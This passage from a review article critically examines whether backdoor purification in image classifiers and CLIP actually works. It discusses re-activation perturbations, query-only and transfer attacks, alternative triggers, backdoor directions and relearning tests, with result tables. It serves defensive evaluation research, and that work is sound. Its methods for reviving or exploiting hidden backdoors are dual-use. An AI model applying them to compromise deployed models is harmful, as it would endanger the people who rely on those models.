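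A larger change to the picture does not always have a larger effect. Doubling an overlay's opacity from 0.1 to 0.2 can change a pixel by up to 0.1 × 255 ≈ 25 levels, yet Min and colleagues' ResNet-18, purified with FT-SAM, responded to the doubled overlay only 2.01% of the time. Zhu and colleagues optimised changes of at most 13 levels, about half as much, and raised the response rate of a Blended model purified with FT-SAM from 12.17% to 99.56%. The optimisation evidently finds the few directions in which a small change matters. These could belong to what is left of the backdoor, or they could be weaknesses that any classifier has.

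### Clean models give the target label too

Zhu and colleagues ran the same searches on clean models. The table compares these models' ASR, in per cent, with the purified models' averages over all attacks and purification methods.

| Network and dataset | White-box, clean | White-box, purified | Query-only, clean | Query-only, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00 | 93.92 | 56.98 | 59.93 |
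| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76 | 71.04 | 14.02 | 40.81 |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.33 | 67.14 | 50.87 | 61.81 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80 | 85.15 | 43.60 | 51.04 |

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, most of the effect also occurs in models without a backdoor. The white-box search made clean models give the target label 85.00% of the time, compared with an average of 93.92% for purified models. The purified average includes the four models that Neural Cleanse left unchanged. Without them, it falls to 93.29%, and the query-only average falls from 59.93% to 56.40%, slightly below the 56.98% for clean models. The query-only test therefore provides no evidence in this setting that purified models are more vulnerable than clean ones.

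The white-box gap of about 8 percentage points is still some evidence of a leftover backdoor. With rates this close to 100%, there is little room for a larger difference, and the search failed on 15% of images with clean models but only 7% with purified ones. The difference is much clearer on Tiny ImageNet, where the rates were 39.76% for clean models and 71.04% for purified ones. Its 200 classes probably make it harder to push most pictures towards one particular label, which lowers the rate for clean models and makes the effect of a leftover backdoor easier to see. But these averages also cover all six methods, and failed repairs may inflate them too.

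Some altered triggers worked better after purification than the original trigger had before it. In the BadNets model, the original trigger worked 93.79% of the time before purification and 1.46% after FST, while the altered trigger worked 97.93% of the time after FST. A weakened backdoor alone would be unlikely to outperform an intact one, so the perturbation must also contribute to the attack's success.

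Purification can also change how easily small perturbations fool a model, whether or not it removes the backdoor. I-BAU and SAU train models to resist such perturbations, so a low ASR after SAU may reflect general robustness. Other kinds of fine-tuning on a few images could make a model easier to fool. A good control would be a clean model put through the same purification. If SAU lowered the ASR equally on clean and backdoored models, the low ASR would not be evidence that SAU removes backdoors especially well.

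The ASR also depends on the limit on the perturbation. It was low when Zhu and colleagues allowed only tiny changes, and approached 100% for every purification method when they allowed large ones. The useful limits are in between, where perturbations mostly fail on clean models but may work on purified ones. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 0.05 per pixel looks too high. The smallest limit at which half the images get the target label would be a better basis for comparing models.

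Zhu and colleagues answer part of this objection in the slides for their conference talk. They compared the altered trigger with an ordinary universal adversarial perturbation, which does not start from the trigger. The search was easier and faster when it started from the trigger. The altered trigger was also less sensitive to random noise, and it activated the model in much the same way as the original trigger had, while the ordinary perturbation did not. These differences are better evidence of a leftover backdoor than a high ASR, because they would not obviously appear if the altered trigger were just another adversarial perturbation. The evidence would be more convincing with the same comparison on a clean model, where starting from the trigger should help the search little or not at all, although a large patch might help in any model by hiding part of the picture.

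### Searching without the model's weights

The query-only search is less reliable than the white-box search and sometimes made the trigger less effective. After NAD, the original Blended trigger still worked 47.64% of the time, but the altered one worked only 14.14% of the time. For LF, the ASR fell from 75.47% to 17.01%. A low query-only ASR is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe, because the search may have got stuck. Using more triggered images improved the white-box search on Blended models but made little difference to the query-only search.

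Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a defender could disrupt the search by adding random noise to every query. For FT-SAM, where the ASR without noise was 87.29%, noise of up to 0.01 per pixel did not help. Noise of up to 0.05 lowered clean accuracy to 70.12%, from 92.13% at the lowest noise level, but the ASR was still 74.57%.

A third version needs no access to the purified model while searching. The tester purifies copies of the backdoored model with other methods, finds a perturbation that works on those, and tries it on the target. Zhu and colleagues split the six methods into two groups of three and used each group to attack the other. The average ASR was 80.55% for SAU and 70.33% for FST, with large differences between attacks. For FST, it was 98.69% with WaNet and 21.79% with Trojan. (In the preprint, the transfer results for FT-SAM repeat the white-box results for I-BAU digit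 for digit, apparently by mistake, so they are best ignored.)

These rates are hard to compare with the white-box ones because the transfer test used more triggered images and a different limit on the perturbation. It capped the perturbation's overall size (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) at 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so an evenly spread perturbation could change each by 1/√3,072 ≈ 0.018, or about 5 brightness levels.

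Successful transfer between purified models is not by itself evidence of a backdoor. All the purified models for a given attack started as the same network, and fine-tuned copies of one network are likely to share ordinary weaknesses too. The comparison with clean models did not test transfer, so it is unclear how well a perturbation would transfer between differently fine-tuned copies of a clean model.

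*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) used a published query-based re-activation attack to compare traffic-sign models purified with SAU, FT-SAM and IMS, the paper's own pruning method. The attack makes a separate change for each image and can query the model without limit. Across five backdoor attacks and two networks, the ASR averaged 40% for SAU, 60% for IMS and 61% for FT-SAM. For SAU, it ranged from 0.41% for BadNets to 70.68% for SSBA, both on a ResNet.

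Dunnett and colleagues did not test clean models. Zhu and colleagues had reached 50.87% on clean traffic-sign models using only queries and a single perturbation for all images, which is harder to find than one for each image. Clean models could therefore produce the same averages of 40% to 61%. The averages are more useful for ranking the methods, though SAU's lead may again come from general robustness.

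Dunnett and colleagues also measured recovery accuracy on the altered images, and SAU had hardly any advantage on this measure. On the ResNet with the Input-Aware backdoor, SAU limited the ASR to 22.81%, but recovery accuracy was less than a third of the model's original clean accuracy. The purified model must therefore have given at least 45% of the images a wrong label other than the target. Some of these errors may come from the purification, but the result is consistent with the search often pushing images away from their true class without pushing them towards the backdoor's label.

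### Models that match pictures with captions

Zhu and colleagues also tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with captions. It classifies a picture by finding the label text that fits best. They fine-tuned it on 500,000 pairs of pictures and captions, 1,500 of them poisoned to make triggered pictures match "banana". They then purified the model with two methods, ordinary fine-tuning on clean pairs and CleanCLIP, which also trains the model on pictures alone and on text alone to weaken the link between the trigger and the caption.

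The test used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The table gives the ASR for CleanCLIP as a percentage. SIG is a pattern of faint stripes, and TrojanVQA is an attack first designed for models that answer questions about pictures.

| Attack | Before purification | After CleanCLIP | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 96.65 | 17.29 | 57.76 | 47.30 |
| Blended | 97.71 | 18.57 | 89.61 | 72.65 |
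| SIG | 77.71 | 21.68 | 87.04 | 82.55 |
| TrojanVQA | 98.21 | 49.82 | 87.43 | 78.25 |
| Average | 92.57 | 26.84 | 80.46 | 70.19 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the average rose from 56.84% to 92.08% in the white-box test. The tester searched for the perturbation on the caption-matching task, so the altered triggers carried over to ImageNet classification, a task the search did not use.

CleanCLIP reduced the average ASR only to 26.84%, and to 49.82% for TrojanVQA, so these models, unlike the ordinary image classifiers, still had backdoors after purification even by the usual standard. Strengthening a response that is still plainly present is less surprising than reviving one that had nearly vanished. SIG also worked better after re-activation than before purification, as BadNets did on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 classes, the search might rarely succeed on a clean CLIP model, which would make these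 results strong evidence of a leftover backdoor, but the comparison with clean models covers only the ordinary classifiers.

### Perturbations that imitate a retuned model

Min and colleagues included the comparison with an unaffected model in the search itself. They first retuned a copy of the purified model on a few poisoned images, as in their relearning test, until it responded to the original trigger again. They then looked for changes to the picture that would make the purified model respond as the retuned copy did.

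A small network called the generator takes an image x and produces a perturbation δ(x) of at most 16 brightness levels per pixel. Training minimises the average of:

D[ retuned(x), purified(x + δ(x)) ] + α · L[ exact(x + δ(x)), y ]

The first term measures the difference between the purified model's output on the altered image and the retuned model's output on the unaltered one. For a triggered image, the retuned model gives the target label, so the generator has to make the purified model give it too. For a clean image, the retuned model gives the true label, so the perturbation should not make the purified model misclassify it.

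Min and colleagues found that the first term alone also produced perturbations that fooled a clean model. They suspected that these worked like ordinary adversarial examples, so they added the second term as a penalty. The penalty uses a model repaired with the real trigger (exact purification) in place of a clean model, which the attacker may not have. L is large when that model fails to give the altered image its true label y, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The generator therefore has to find changes that work on the purified model but not on the exactly purified one.

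The team tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using four attacks (BadNets, Blended, SSBA and label-consistent) and five purification methods (ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF). Perturbing the trigger raised the attack success rate by an average of 66.13 percentage points, from about 2% to about 68%. The same perturbations rarely produced the target label on a clean model, which was not used to train the generator. They also had little effect on images without the trigger.

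That last result is less informative than it seems. The generator takes the picture as input and was trained on both clean and triggered images, so it could have learned to recognise the trigger itself and add a strong perturbation only when the trigger is present. In that case, the purified model could produce this result without reacting to the trigger at all.

The low ASR on the clean model is stronger evidence, since it rules out perturbations that work on any classifier. It does not quite prove that the perturbations exploit a leftover backdoor, because two networks can differ in their ordinary weaknesses, and the training rewards perturbations that affect one model but not another. A further control would replace the purified model with a clean one and train the generator to make the clean model's outputs match the retuned model's, under the same penalty. If that worked about as often,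 a leftover backdoor would not be needed to explain the high ASR on purified models.

Building the generator requires a retuned copy of the purified model, and therefore the model's weights, so Min and colleagues' term "query-based attack" describes only how the method is used after training. The method also requires the relearning test to succeed, because the generator is trained to imitate the response to the trigger that retuning restores. In their additional experiments, the team left out the purification methods for which retuning did not restore this response.

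An attacker without the target model's weights could train the generator on a model they had purified themselves and hope that it also works on the target. When Min and colleagues tested perturbations made for one purification method on models purified with the others, the ASR averaged 32.1%. This is far below the 70% to 80% that Zhu and colleagues reached for FST and SAU, but it may be better evidence that purified models share a remnant of the backdoor. The model repaired by exact purification is also a fine-tuned copy of the same backdoored network, so the penalty should suppress many of the ordinary weaknesses that such copies share. Zhu and colleagues used no such penalty, and they combined three models in each search instead of one.

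## Triggers that look nothing like the original

The previous tests all used altered versions of the original trigger. Researchers have looked for alternative triggers, which do not resemble the original but produce the same target label. If a model responds to many of these, a defender who removes its response to the known trigger may leave the others working.

The usual explanation is that a backdoor is a region of feature space. A classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and its last layer chooses a label from them. Each list is a point in feature space, which has one dimension per number. On this view, poisoned training creates a region where the model gives the target label, and the original trigger is only one way to move a picture into it. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) similarly describes a backdoor as a universal shortcut to the target label. Its defence plants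 such shortcuts on purpose to catch attackers whose searches find them.

Any classifier gives each label to an enormous number of possible images, so an alternative trigger is evidence of a backdoor only if it works because of the poisoning.

### Many patches open the same backdoor

Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, planted a 3 × 3 patch in a CIFAR-10 model and tried to reconstruct it. Each attempt gave a different patch, and many of these worked more often than the original. They therefore trained a generator, a small network that turns random numbers into patches, to cover all the patches that work. Training tries to make this sum small:

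max(0, b − F) − a·H

F is the average probability of the target label when a patch is on the picture, b is a threshold, H is an estimate of how varied the patches are, and a is the weight given to variety. If b is 0.8, a patch with an F of 0.6 adds 0.2 to the sum, and one with an F of 0.8 or more adds nothing. Once the patches reach the threshold, the generator can lower the sum only by making them more varied. For a model with a checkerboard trigger, the generator produced the checkerboard, its negative and patterns in between.

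The team tested 51 black-and-white triggers, which represent all 512 possible ones if rotations, mirror images and negatives count as the same. After they unlearned the backdoor with a single reconstructed patch, the original trigger's attack success rate (ASR) was between 2.4% and 51.4%. When they used patches from a generator trained at a threshold of 0.9, the ASR averaged 3.4% and never exceeded 5.9%. Unlearning with the original trigger gave an ASR of 2.4%.

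Qiao and colleagues also searched for patches for each of the other nine classes. The average ASR was above 94.3% for the true target class and below 5.8% for every other class. This is good evidence that the patches exploited the backdoor, because the same search on the same model produced patches that rarely worked for other classes. The search was also tightly limited, since each patch had only nine pixels and had to work on many pictures. However, the team tested the repaired model only with the original trigger, so other patches may still have worked on it.

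### Triggers made by people who never saw the original

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, asked whether an outsider could take over a backdoor with access to the model and some test images, but not to the trigger or the training data.

A triggered image is an adversarial example, but searching for other adversarial examples usually produces faint noise, which gives a person little help in finding new triggers. Sun and colleagues therefore made the classifier more robust first. They added random noise to many copies of each picture, removed the noise with a second network and took the classifier's most common label. Adversarial examples for this combined system contained visible patches of colour, often in the colours of the trigger. A person then picked out a suspicious area and used its colour, or a crop of it,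 as a new trigger.

On each of six ImageNet classifiers, the best patch made this way had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the original trigger. For one BadNets model with five classes, the ASR was 89.20% for the new patch and 72.60% for the original. Random crops from the same adversarial examples reached only 8% to 20% across the six models. In another test, the original trigger was black and white, like the pandas in the pictures, and no obvious colour patches appeared. Two noisy crops that looked nothing like that trigger had ASRs of 88.60% and 83.00%, compared with 75.80% for the trigger.

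The team also had 15 people with basic knowledge of machine learning examine models from TrojAI, a public collection of clean and poisoned classifiers. The five who used the full method made triggers that worked 97% of the time on poisoned models and 6% on clean ones. This difference is the clearest evidence that alternative triggers can depend on a backdoor, since the same people used the same method on both kinds of model.

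Neither study tested whether alternative triggers still work after purification. Qiao and colleagues tested only the original trigger after unlearning, and Sun and colleagues did not purify their models. Both studies also used patch triggers, so their results may not apply to overlay or warping triggers.

### The backdoor direction

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for alternative triggers in purified models. They began by measuring how the original trigger changes a model's features. They took correctly classified images, added the trigger to copies of them, and calculated the average features of each set. The backdoor direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1:

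d = (m_trig − m_clean) / ‖m_trig − m_clean‖

Here m_trig and m_clean are the average features with and without the trigger, and the vertical bars mean length. In a ResNet-18, the features are the 512 numbers that go into the last layer.

To check that this direction matters, the team moved a BadNets model's features for 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along it. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% at the start to about 90% at 0.6 of the displacement that the trigger causes, and to close to 100% at the full displacement.

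This confirms that the direction leads to the target label, but much of the result follows from how the last layer works. That layer scores each class with a weighted sum of the features. Moving the features in a straight line therefore changes each score at a constant rate, and converting the scores to probabilities produces an S-shaped curve. A rise from 7% to 90% multiplies the odds of the target label by about 120. If the odds keep growing at the same rate, the probability at the full displacement is about 99.5%, roughly what the team found. Moving a clean model's features from the average of all images towards the average aeroplane should give a similar curve for the label "aeroplane".

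The search itself changes a picture x to make this quantity large:

log p_t(x) + β · ⟨φ(x), d⟩

The first term rises with the probability p_t of the target label. In the second term, the angle brackets measure how far the image's features, φ(x), extend along the backdoor direction, and β sets the term's weight. The search takes up to 200 small steps and finds a separate perturbation for each image.

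The search succeeded 63% to 100% of the time on backdoored models before purification, depending on the attack, network and dataset. Its success did not closely follow the strength of the backdoor. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the WaNet trigger worked only 53.91% of the time on a ResNet-18, but the search succeeded on 98.66% of images. The Input-Aware trigger worked 85.56% of the time, and the search succeeded on 79.96% of images. If the search mainly exploited the backdoor, one would expect it to do better where the backdoor is stronger.

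### The same search after purification

Abad and colleagues then used NAD and BAN to purify ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. BAN fine-tunes a model while adding disruptive noise to its neurons, because such noise tends to push a backdoored model towards the target label. For NAD, they used a model trained on clean data as the teacher, which a real defender would rarely have. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

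| Attack | NAD, original trigger | NAD, search | BAN, original trigger | BAN, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8.92 | 63.38 | 11.73 | 80.88 |
| WaNet | 10.37 | 68.06 | 8.58 | 81.96 |
| Blended | 7.86 | 79.11 | 9.44 | 87.48 |
| Input-Aware | 10.43 | 85.02 | 21.13 | 74.22 |

Most of these repairs removed the response to the original trigger, which then gave the target label about as often as it does on clean models, roughly 10% of the time. The exception is Input-Aware after BAN, at 21.13%. The search still succeeded on most images in every case.

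The size of the perturbations matters a great deal here. In the main experiments, the search could change each pixel by up to 32/255, or 32 brightness levels. The paper gives a default of 8 levels in its appendix but does not specify the limit for the purified models. The Input-Aware results suggest it was 32. At 8 levels, a plain targeted search succeeded only 22.34% of the time on the Input-Aware model before purification, so a success rate of 85.02% after NAD would be surprising with the same limit.

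The team also tried exact purification. The original trigger's ASR fell to about chance for every attack except Input-Aware. Many perturbations found before purification still worked, and new searches on the purified models also succeeded. Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor was still there. But Min and colleagues used an exactly purified model as a substitute for a clean one, so success on such a model could equally mean that the search does not need a backdoor.

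In a further experiment, the defender unlearned the alternative triggers instead of the original one by fine-tuning each model on the perturbed images with their true labels. The team then ran the search again. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8 levels. The first column is for the plain search, which rewards only the target label.

| Attack | Plain search before unlearning | Unlearned perturbations | New search after unlearning |
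|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.18 | 97.70 | 97.24 |
| WaNet | 99.07 | 99.28 | 99.04 |
| Blended | 96.99 | 95.73 | 95.13 |
| Input-Aware | 22.34 | 17.76 | 10.39 |

Abad and colleagues think unlearning failed because it suppressed only one trigger in the region. The middle column suggests a simpler explanation, that the fine-tuning had little effect. The models still gave the target label for the perturbations they had been trained to resist, at nearly the same rates as for the plain search before unlearning. The results therefore cannot show what happens once a model has unlearned an alternative trigger.

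This may be because each image had its own perturbation, which left no common pattern to unlearn. Qiao and colleagues had more success with patches that worked on many images. I-BAU and SAU also use perturbed images, but generate new ones as the model changes.

### Must alternative triggers exist?

Abad and colleagues say in their abstract that they prove alternative triggers exist and are an inevitable result of backdoor training. The paper gives definitions, assumptions and a geometric argument for this, but no theorem that establishes it.

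They first assume that the trigger is robust, meaning that a triggered image almost always keeps the target label after a small random change. They also assume that a clean image almost always keeps its true label after such a change. These assumptions are compatible even when the trigger itself is a small change, because an image can change in thousands of ways and only a tiny share of them need to be harmful.

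The geometric argument starts from the team's finding that the last layer gives the backdoor direction a large weight for the target label and little weight for other labels. The team assumes that the trigger moves most images well along this direction. Any other change that moves the features the same way will then also favour the target label. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and a ResNet-18 reduces them to 512 features, so many different changes to an image should have the same effect on its features.

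The robustness assumption implies that other triggers exist, but only ones that differ from the original by a little noise. The reduction from 3,072 values to 512 does not guarantee that a pattern that looks quite different can reach the region within the limit on pixel changes. The same reduction happens in clean models, where it would equally suggest that many different changes lead to the label "aeroplane".

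The definition of the backdoor region is also a problem. The team first describes the region as part of the set of features that receive the target label, but later defines it as the whole set. Under the second definition, if the target label is "aeroplane", the region includes an ordinary photograph of an aeroplane and every successful adversarial example. Almost any classifier then has alternative triggers, with or without a backdoor.

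For purified models, the argument also depends on the last layer keeping its large weight on the backdoor direction. Abad and colleagues infer that it does from the success of their search. Measuring the weights before and after purification would test this directly.

### A surviving backdoor or an ordinary adversarial example?

Abad and colleagues tested clean models only with the original trigger. They did not run their search or the plain targeted search on a clean model. Without this control, the results after NAD and BAN could reflect a surviving backdoor or the ordinary fragility of image classifiers.

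Ordinary fragility could easily explain the purified models' scores. Zhu and colleagues' white-box search succeeded 85% of the time on clean CIFAR-10 models, using one perturbation for all images and changes of at most 13 levels. Abad and colleagues used a separate perturbation for each image and probably a limit of 32 levels, both of which make the search easier. A clean model might therefore score at least as high as the purified ones.

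Abad and colleagues recognise that a targeted search may reach the target label without using the backdoor, and they added the backdoor direction to their search to rule this out. The resulting features aligned more closely with that direction than those from the plain search, but the new search was designed to reward that alignment, and the two searches had similar success rates. The reward also does not force a perturbation to use the backdoor, because the search can raise the target probability by other means and still increase the alignment.

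Another reason alignment in the last layer is weak evidence is that some alignment is likely whatever the cause. The backdoor direction leads from ordinary features to features that receive the target label, and any perturbation that produces this label also has to move the features towards ones that receive it.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tested this by looking at earlier layers. A vision transformer divides a picture into squares and processes them through a series of layers. The team calculated a backdoor direction for each layer. Removing one of these directions from a model's weights nearly always removed the response to the trigger, which shows that the directions affect the output. The team then made untargeted adversarial examples, which only need to cause an error, with changes of up to 8 levels. They compared the examples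 that happened to receive the target label with those that received other wrong labels.

For WaNet and BPP, another attack with a barely visible trigger, the examples with the target label were more aligned with the backdoor direction from the middle layers onwards. This suggests that these examples used part of the backdoor's mechanism. For BadNets, the difference appeared only in the final layers, and Karayalçin and colleagues attribute it mostly to the target label itself. Abad and colleagues measured alignment just before the last layer, where it would be hardest to tell an ordinary adversarial example from one that uses the backdoor. Alignment in the middle layers would be better evidence of backdoor use, especially if a clean model did not show it.

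A backdoor can also affect which errors a model makes. In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) made untargeted adversarial examples for clean and backdoored CIFAR-10 models. The clean model's errors were spread evenly over the classes, while models with a WaNet backdoor gave the target label more than 40% of the time. The backdoored models' adversarial examples also had features closer to those of triggered images. For WaNet, the average distance was 15.85, compared with 48.13 for the clean model. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports the same similarity and suggests that searching for an adversarial example may tend to activate the neurons that respond to the trigger. Some of the similarity probably comes from the shared target label.

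Abad and colleagues found the opposite in their untargeted test. The target label was among the least common errors, and for WaNet on CIFAR-10 it made up only 1.03% of the results. Among other differences between the two studies, Mu and colleagues adjusted the size of the perturbations for each attack, and their WaNet trigger worked 99.50% of the time, compared with 60.29% for Abad and colleagues. The number of classes may matter too. On CIFAR-10, Karayalçin and colleagues got results closer to those of Mu and colleagues, but on CIFAR-100 the target label was often not the most common error.

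Where the effect occurs, it offers a fairly easy way to test purified models. If a purified model's untargeted errors still favour the target label and a clean model's do not, ordinary fragility is a less likely explanation. A single alternative trigger that works on many images would be stronger evidence than a separate perturbation for each image. Abad and colleagues leave the search for such a trigger to future work, and the results of Zhu and colleagues show that it would also need a clean model as a control.

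### Unseen triggers designed in advance

An attacker can also plan for alternative triggers before training. Feng and colleagues' Lilith attack, for example, combines one training trigger with unseen variants. Across 75 combinations of dataset, network and poisoning rate, the unseen variants' average attack success rate was never more than 5.4 percentage points below the training trigger's.

Feng and colleagues give a condition under which a variant is sure to work. It compares two quantities in feature space:

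r < g / (2L)

The reach, r, is the distance between the average features of images with the training trigger and those of images with the variant, plus a radius that covers most of the variant's images. The margin, g, is the target label's score minus the next-highest score, measured at the training trigger's average. L is the most that any score can change per unit of distance. The factor of 2 is needed because the target's score may fall while another rises.

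Suppose the lead is 6 and L is 1, so the reach must be below 3. If a variant's average is 1.5 units away and 95% of its images are within 1.2 units of that average, the reach is 2.7, so the variant works on at least 95% of images. If the average is instead 2 units away, the reach is 3.2, and the variant may still work but is not guaranteed to. Feng and colleagues did not calculate L for their networks, so the condition explains why variants can work but cannot be used to predict which ones will.

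Their experiments partly support this account. Average ASR rose from 75.0% to 93.5% when they kept only the random variants whose features were close to those of the training trigger. But variants spread evenly over the range reached 91.4%, apparently without this selection, so it is unclear how much the selection contributed.

The variants also survived mirroring, resizing and compression. Besides FST, the defences that worked best were SSL-Cleanse and DBD, which acts during training and so is not a purification method. This fits the condition, because a repair that reduces the target label's lead also shrinks the distance within which variants are sure to work. Variants far from the training trigger should lose that guarantee first. Abad and colleagues describe a different situation, in which the original trigger stops working but very different patterns still work.

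Feng and colleagues did not test their variants on clean models either. They designed the training trigger on a separate model to push images towards the target class, and at their strongest point the triggers change some pixels by about 27 levels on average. Part of the triggers' effect might therefore not depend on the poisoning. Variants from outside the permitted range failed, so not every pattern works, but patterns chosen to push images towards the target class might still work on a clean model.

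## Relearning tests on purified models

In a relearning test, the tester briefly fine-tunes a purified model on a small set of images, a few of which carry the original trigger and the target label, and then measures the attack success rate (ASR) on new images with the trigger. A clean control model goes through the same fine-tuning. If the few poisoned images restore the backdoor in the purified model but don't teach it to the clean model, the purified model must have kept something that made the backdoor easier to learn.

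The test does not search for a pattern that works, so ordinary adversarial examples cannot explain a high ASR. But any network can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned images, so the test's result is meaningful only when compared with the clean control's.

### Five epochs with a handful of poisoned images

Min and colleagues call their version of the test the Retuning Attack. For CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned each purified model on 1,000 images for five epochs, or passes through the set. They included one poisoned image for Blended, two for the label-consistent attack, five for BadNets and ten for SSBA. The rest were clean and correctly labeled, which helped the model keep its accuracy. The results are averages over three random seeds.

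At a poisoning rate of 5%, 2,500 of the 50,000 original training images carried the trigger. The relearning set contained only 1 to 10 poisoned images, or 0.04% to 0.4% of that number. The table gives the ASR in per cent after relearning for a ResNet-18 originally trained at this poisoning rate.

| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control | 0.20 | 8.12 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
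| Exact purification | 1.08 | 4.93 | 2.47 | 0.41 |
| ANP | 100 | 54.93 | 82.74 | 97.92 |
| I-BAU | 100 | 100 | 93.99 | 99.29 |
| FT-SAM | 100 | 78.93 | 72.20 | 97.91 |
| FST | 100 | 99.87 | 85.53 | 90.36 |
| BTI-DBF | 100 | 99.80 | 68.57 | 99.97 |

Before relearning, the attack success rate for the five practical purification methods never exceeded 5.77% and averaged 1.9%. After relearning, it averaged 91.1%, and BadNets succeeded on every image regardless of which method had purified the model. Clean accuracy stayed above 91%.

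The useful measure is the purified model's ASR minus the clean control's, because a single poisoned image taught even the clean model a little of the backdoor. For the Blended backdoor after ANP, the difference is 54.93 − 8.12 = 46.81 percentage points. The purified model started at 0.30% and the clean control at 0.90%, so comparing their increases instead gives (54.93 − 0.30) − (8.12 − 0.90) = 47.41 points, which is nearly the same. For exact purification, the difference in final ASR is 4.93 − 8.12 = −3.19 points, so the test found no sign of a leftover backdoor.

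Differences of a few points in ASR mean little, because the clean control's ASR can differ by more than five points between reported results. Min and colleagues also report results for a poisoning rate of 1%, where the clean control's ASR for Blended is 2.77% instead of 8.12%. The poisoning rate cannot explain this, since the clean model had no poisoned training images in either case. The gap probably comes from a different run or a different choice of poisoned image.

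### Weaker returns and one failure

The backdoor did not always come back so strongly. On a ResNet-50 purified with I-BAU, BadNets reached only 17.94%, compared with 4.10% for the clean control. On a DenseNet-161 purified with FT-SAM, the label-consistent attack reached 12.23%, about eight points above the clean control's 4.44%.

In one case the backdoor did not return. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the Blended backdoor had an ASR of 0.82% after ANP and relearning, below the clean control's 2.77%. ANP seems to have removed the backdoor, which was not especially hard to relearn, since it returned to at least 95% after I-BAU, FST and BTI-DBF. ANP did worse at higher poisoning rates, with an ASR of 54.93% at 5% and 76.96% at 10%. ASR did not always rise with the poisoning rate, however. With FT-SAM, Blended's ASR fell from 78.93% at 5% to 32.16% at 10%.

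For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have more classes, Min and colleagues used between 10 and 35 poisoned images in sets of 1,000 and 2,000. The ASR after FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF ranged from 38.13% to 100%, while the clean control's ASR never exceeded 2.72%.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) later found much the same in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, where they ran the test on models purified with BTI-DBF, ANP and SAU. The ASR rose above 80% in most cases, while clean models resisted. The result for SAU is new and suggests that training a model to resist small image changes does not stop it from relearning the backdoor.

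The same paper defines complete unlearning as giving the same outputs, on both clean and triggered images, as a model that never learned the backdoor. This is stricter than requiring a low ASR, but it still compares only outputs. Two models with identical outputs can learn at very different speeds, so a relearning test can find a difference that the definition misses. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) likewise treats rapid recovery as a reason not to judge a repair by the ASR alone.

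### The number of examples affects the result

Min and colleagues chose the number of poisoned images separately for each attack. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, they used five because ten would considerably raise a clean model's ASR and make the comparison unreliable.

This is a sensible way to find a setting where the two models differ, but the size of the difference partly reflects the choice of setting, since neither model would learn the backdoor from too few poisoned images and both would learn it from too many. Plotting the ASR against the number of poisoned images for both models would be more informative. It would show, for example, whether a clean model needs twice or twenty times as many images as a purified one to reach an ASR of 50%. It would also allow fairer comparisons between attacks, because a BadNets result based on five images is hard to compare with an SSBA result based on ten.

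Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, had already come closer to such a curve. In a test they called backdoor re-injection, they varied the share of poisoned images from 10% down to 0.01% and tracked the ASR over 25 epochs. When 10% of the images were poisoned, a fine-tuned CIFAR-10 model relearned BadNets to an ASR of 93.5% within two epochs, while a clean model needed seven to reach a similar level. At 1%, the clean model took 15 epochs to reach 81.9%, and repaired models exceeded that in three to six. Measured in epochs, the repaired models learned the backdoor about 2.5 to 5 times as fast as the clean model.

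At 0.1%, the ASR after three epochs was 2.3% for super-fine-tuning and 76.3% for ABL, an older defence. Super-fine-tuning, the paper's own method, alternates between high learning rates, to make the model forget the trigger, and low ones, to preserve its accuracy. ABL had not removed the backdoor before the relearning test. Sha and colleagues report that BadNets still worked 89.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 after ABL, so the 76.3% probably reflects the original backdoor rather than relearning.

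The low figure for super-fine-tuning is also consistent with the results of Min and colleagues. Their five BadNets images made up 0.5% of the relearning set, five times the share in this test. Super-fine-tuning also used the whole clean training set, which defenders rarely have. The Blended backdoor still had an ASR of 95.4% after super-fine-tuning with a tenth of the data and the same maximum learning rate.

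### Other explanations for fast relearning

A purified model could relearn the backdoor quickly for several reasons. It may have kept most of the backdoor and need only a little retraining to restore it. It may have lost the link to the target label but kept neurons that detect the trigger, so a few examples are enough to rebuild the link. Or its features may make small patches and overlays easy to learn, including ones it has never seen.

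The clean control is good evidence against a general explanation of this kind. It has the same architecture and was trained on the same kind of pictures, so it should have similar general features, yet its ASR after relearning never exceeded 8.12%. But it was not purified, and purification may itself make a model learn new patterns faster. As in the tests with altered triggers, a clean model put through the same purification would be a better control. It would also be useful to train the purified model on an unfamiliar trigger, such as a patch of the same size with a different pattern. If it learned the new trigger just as fast, fast relearning would not be evidence that it had retained the old one.

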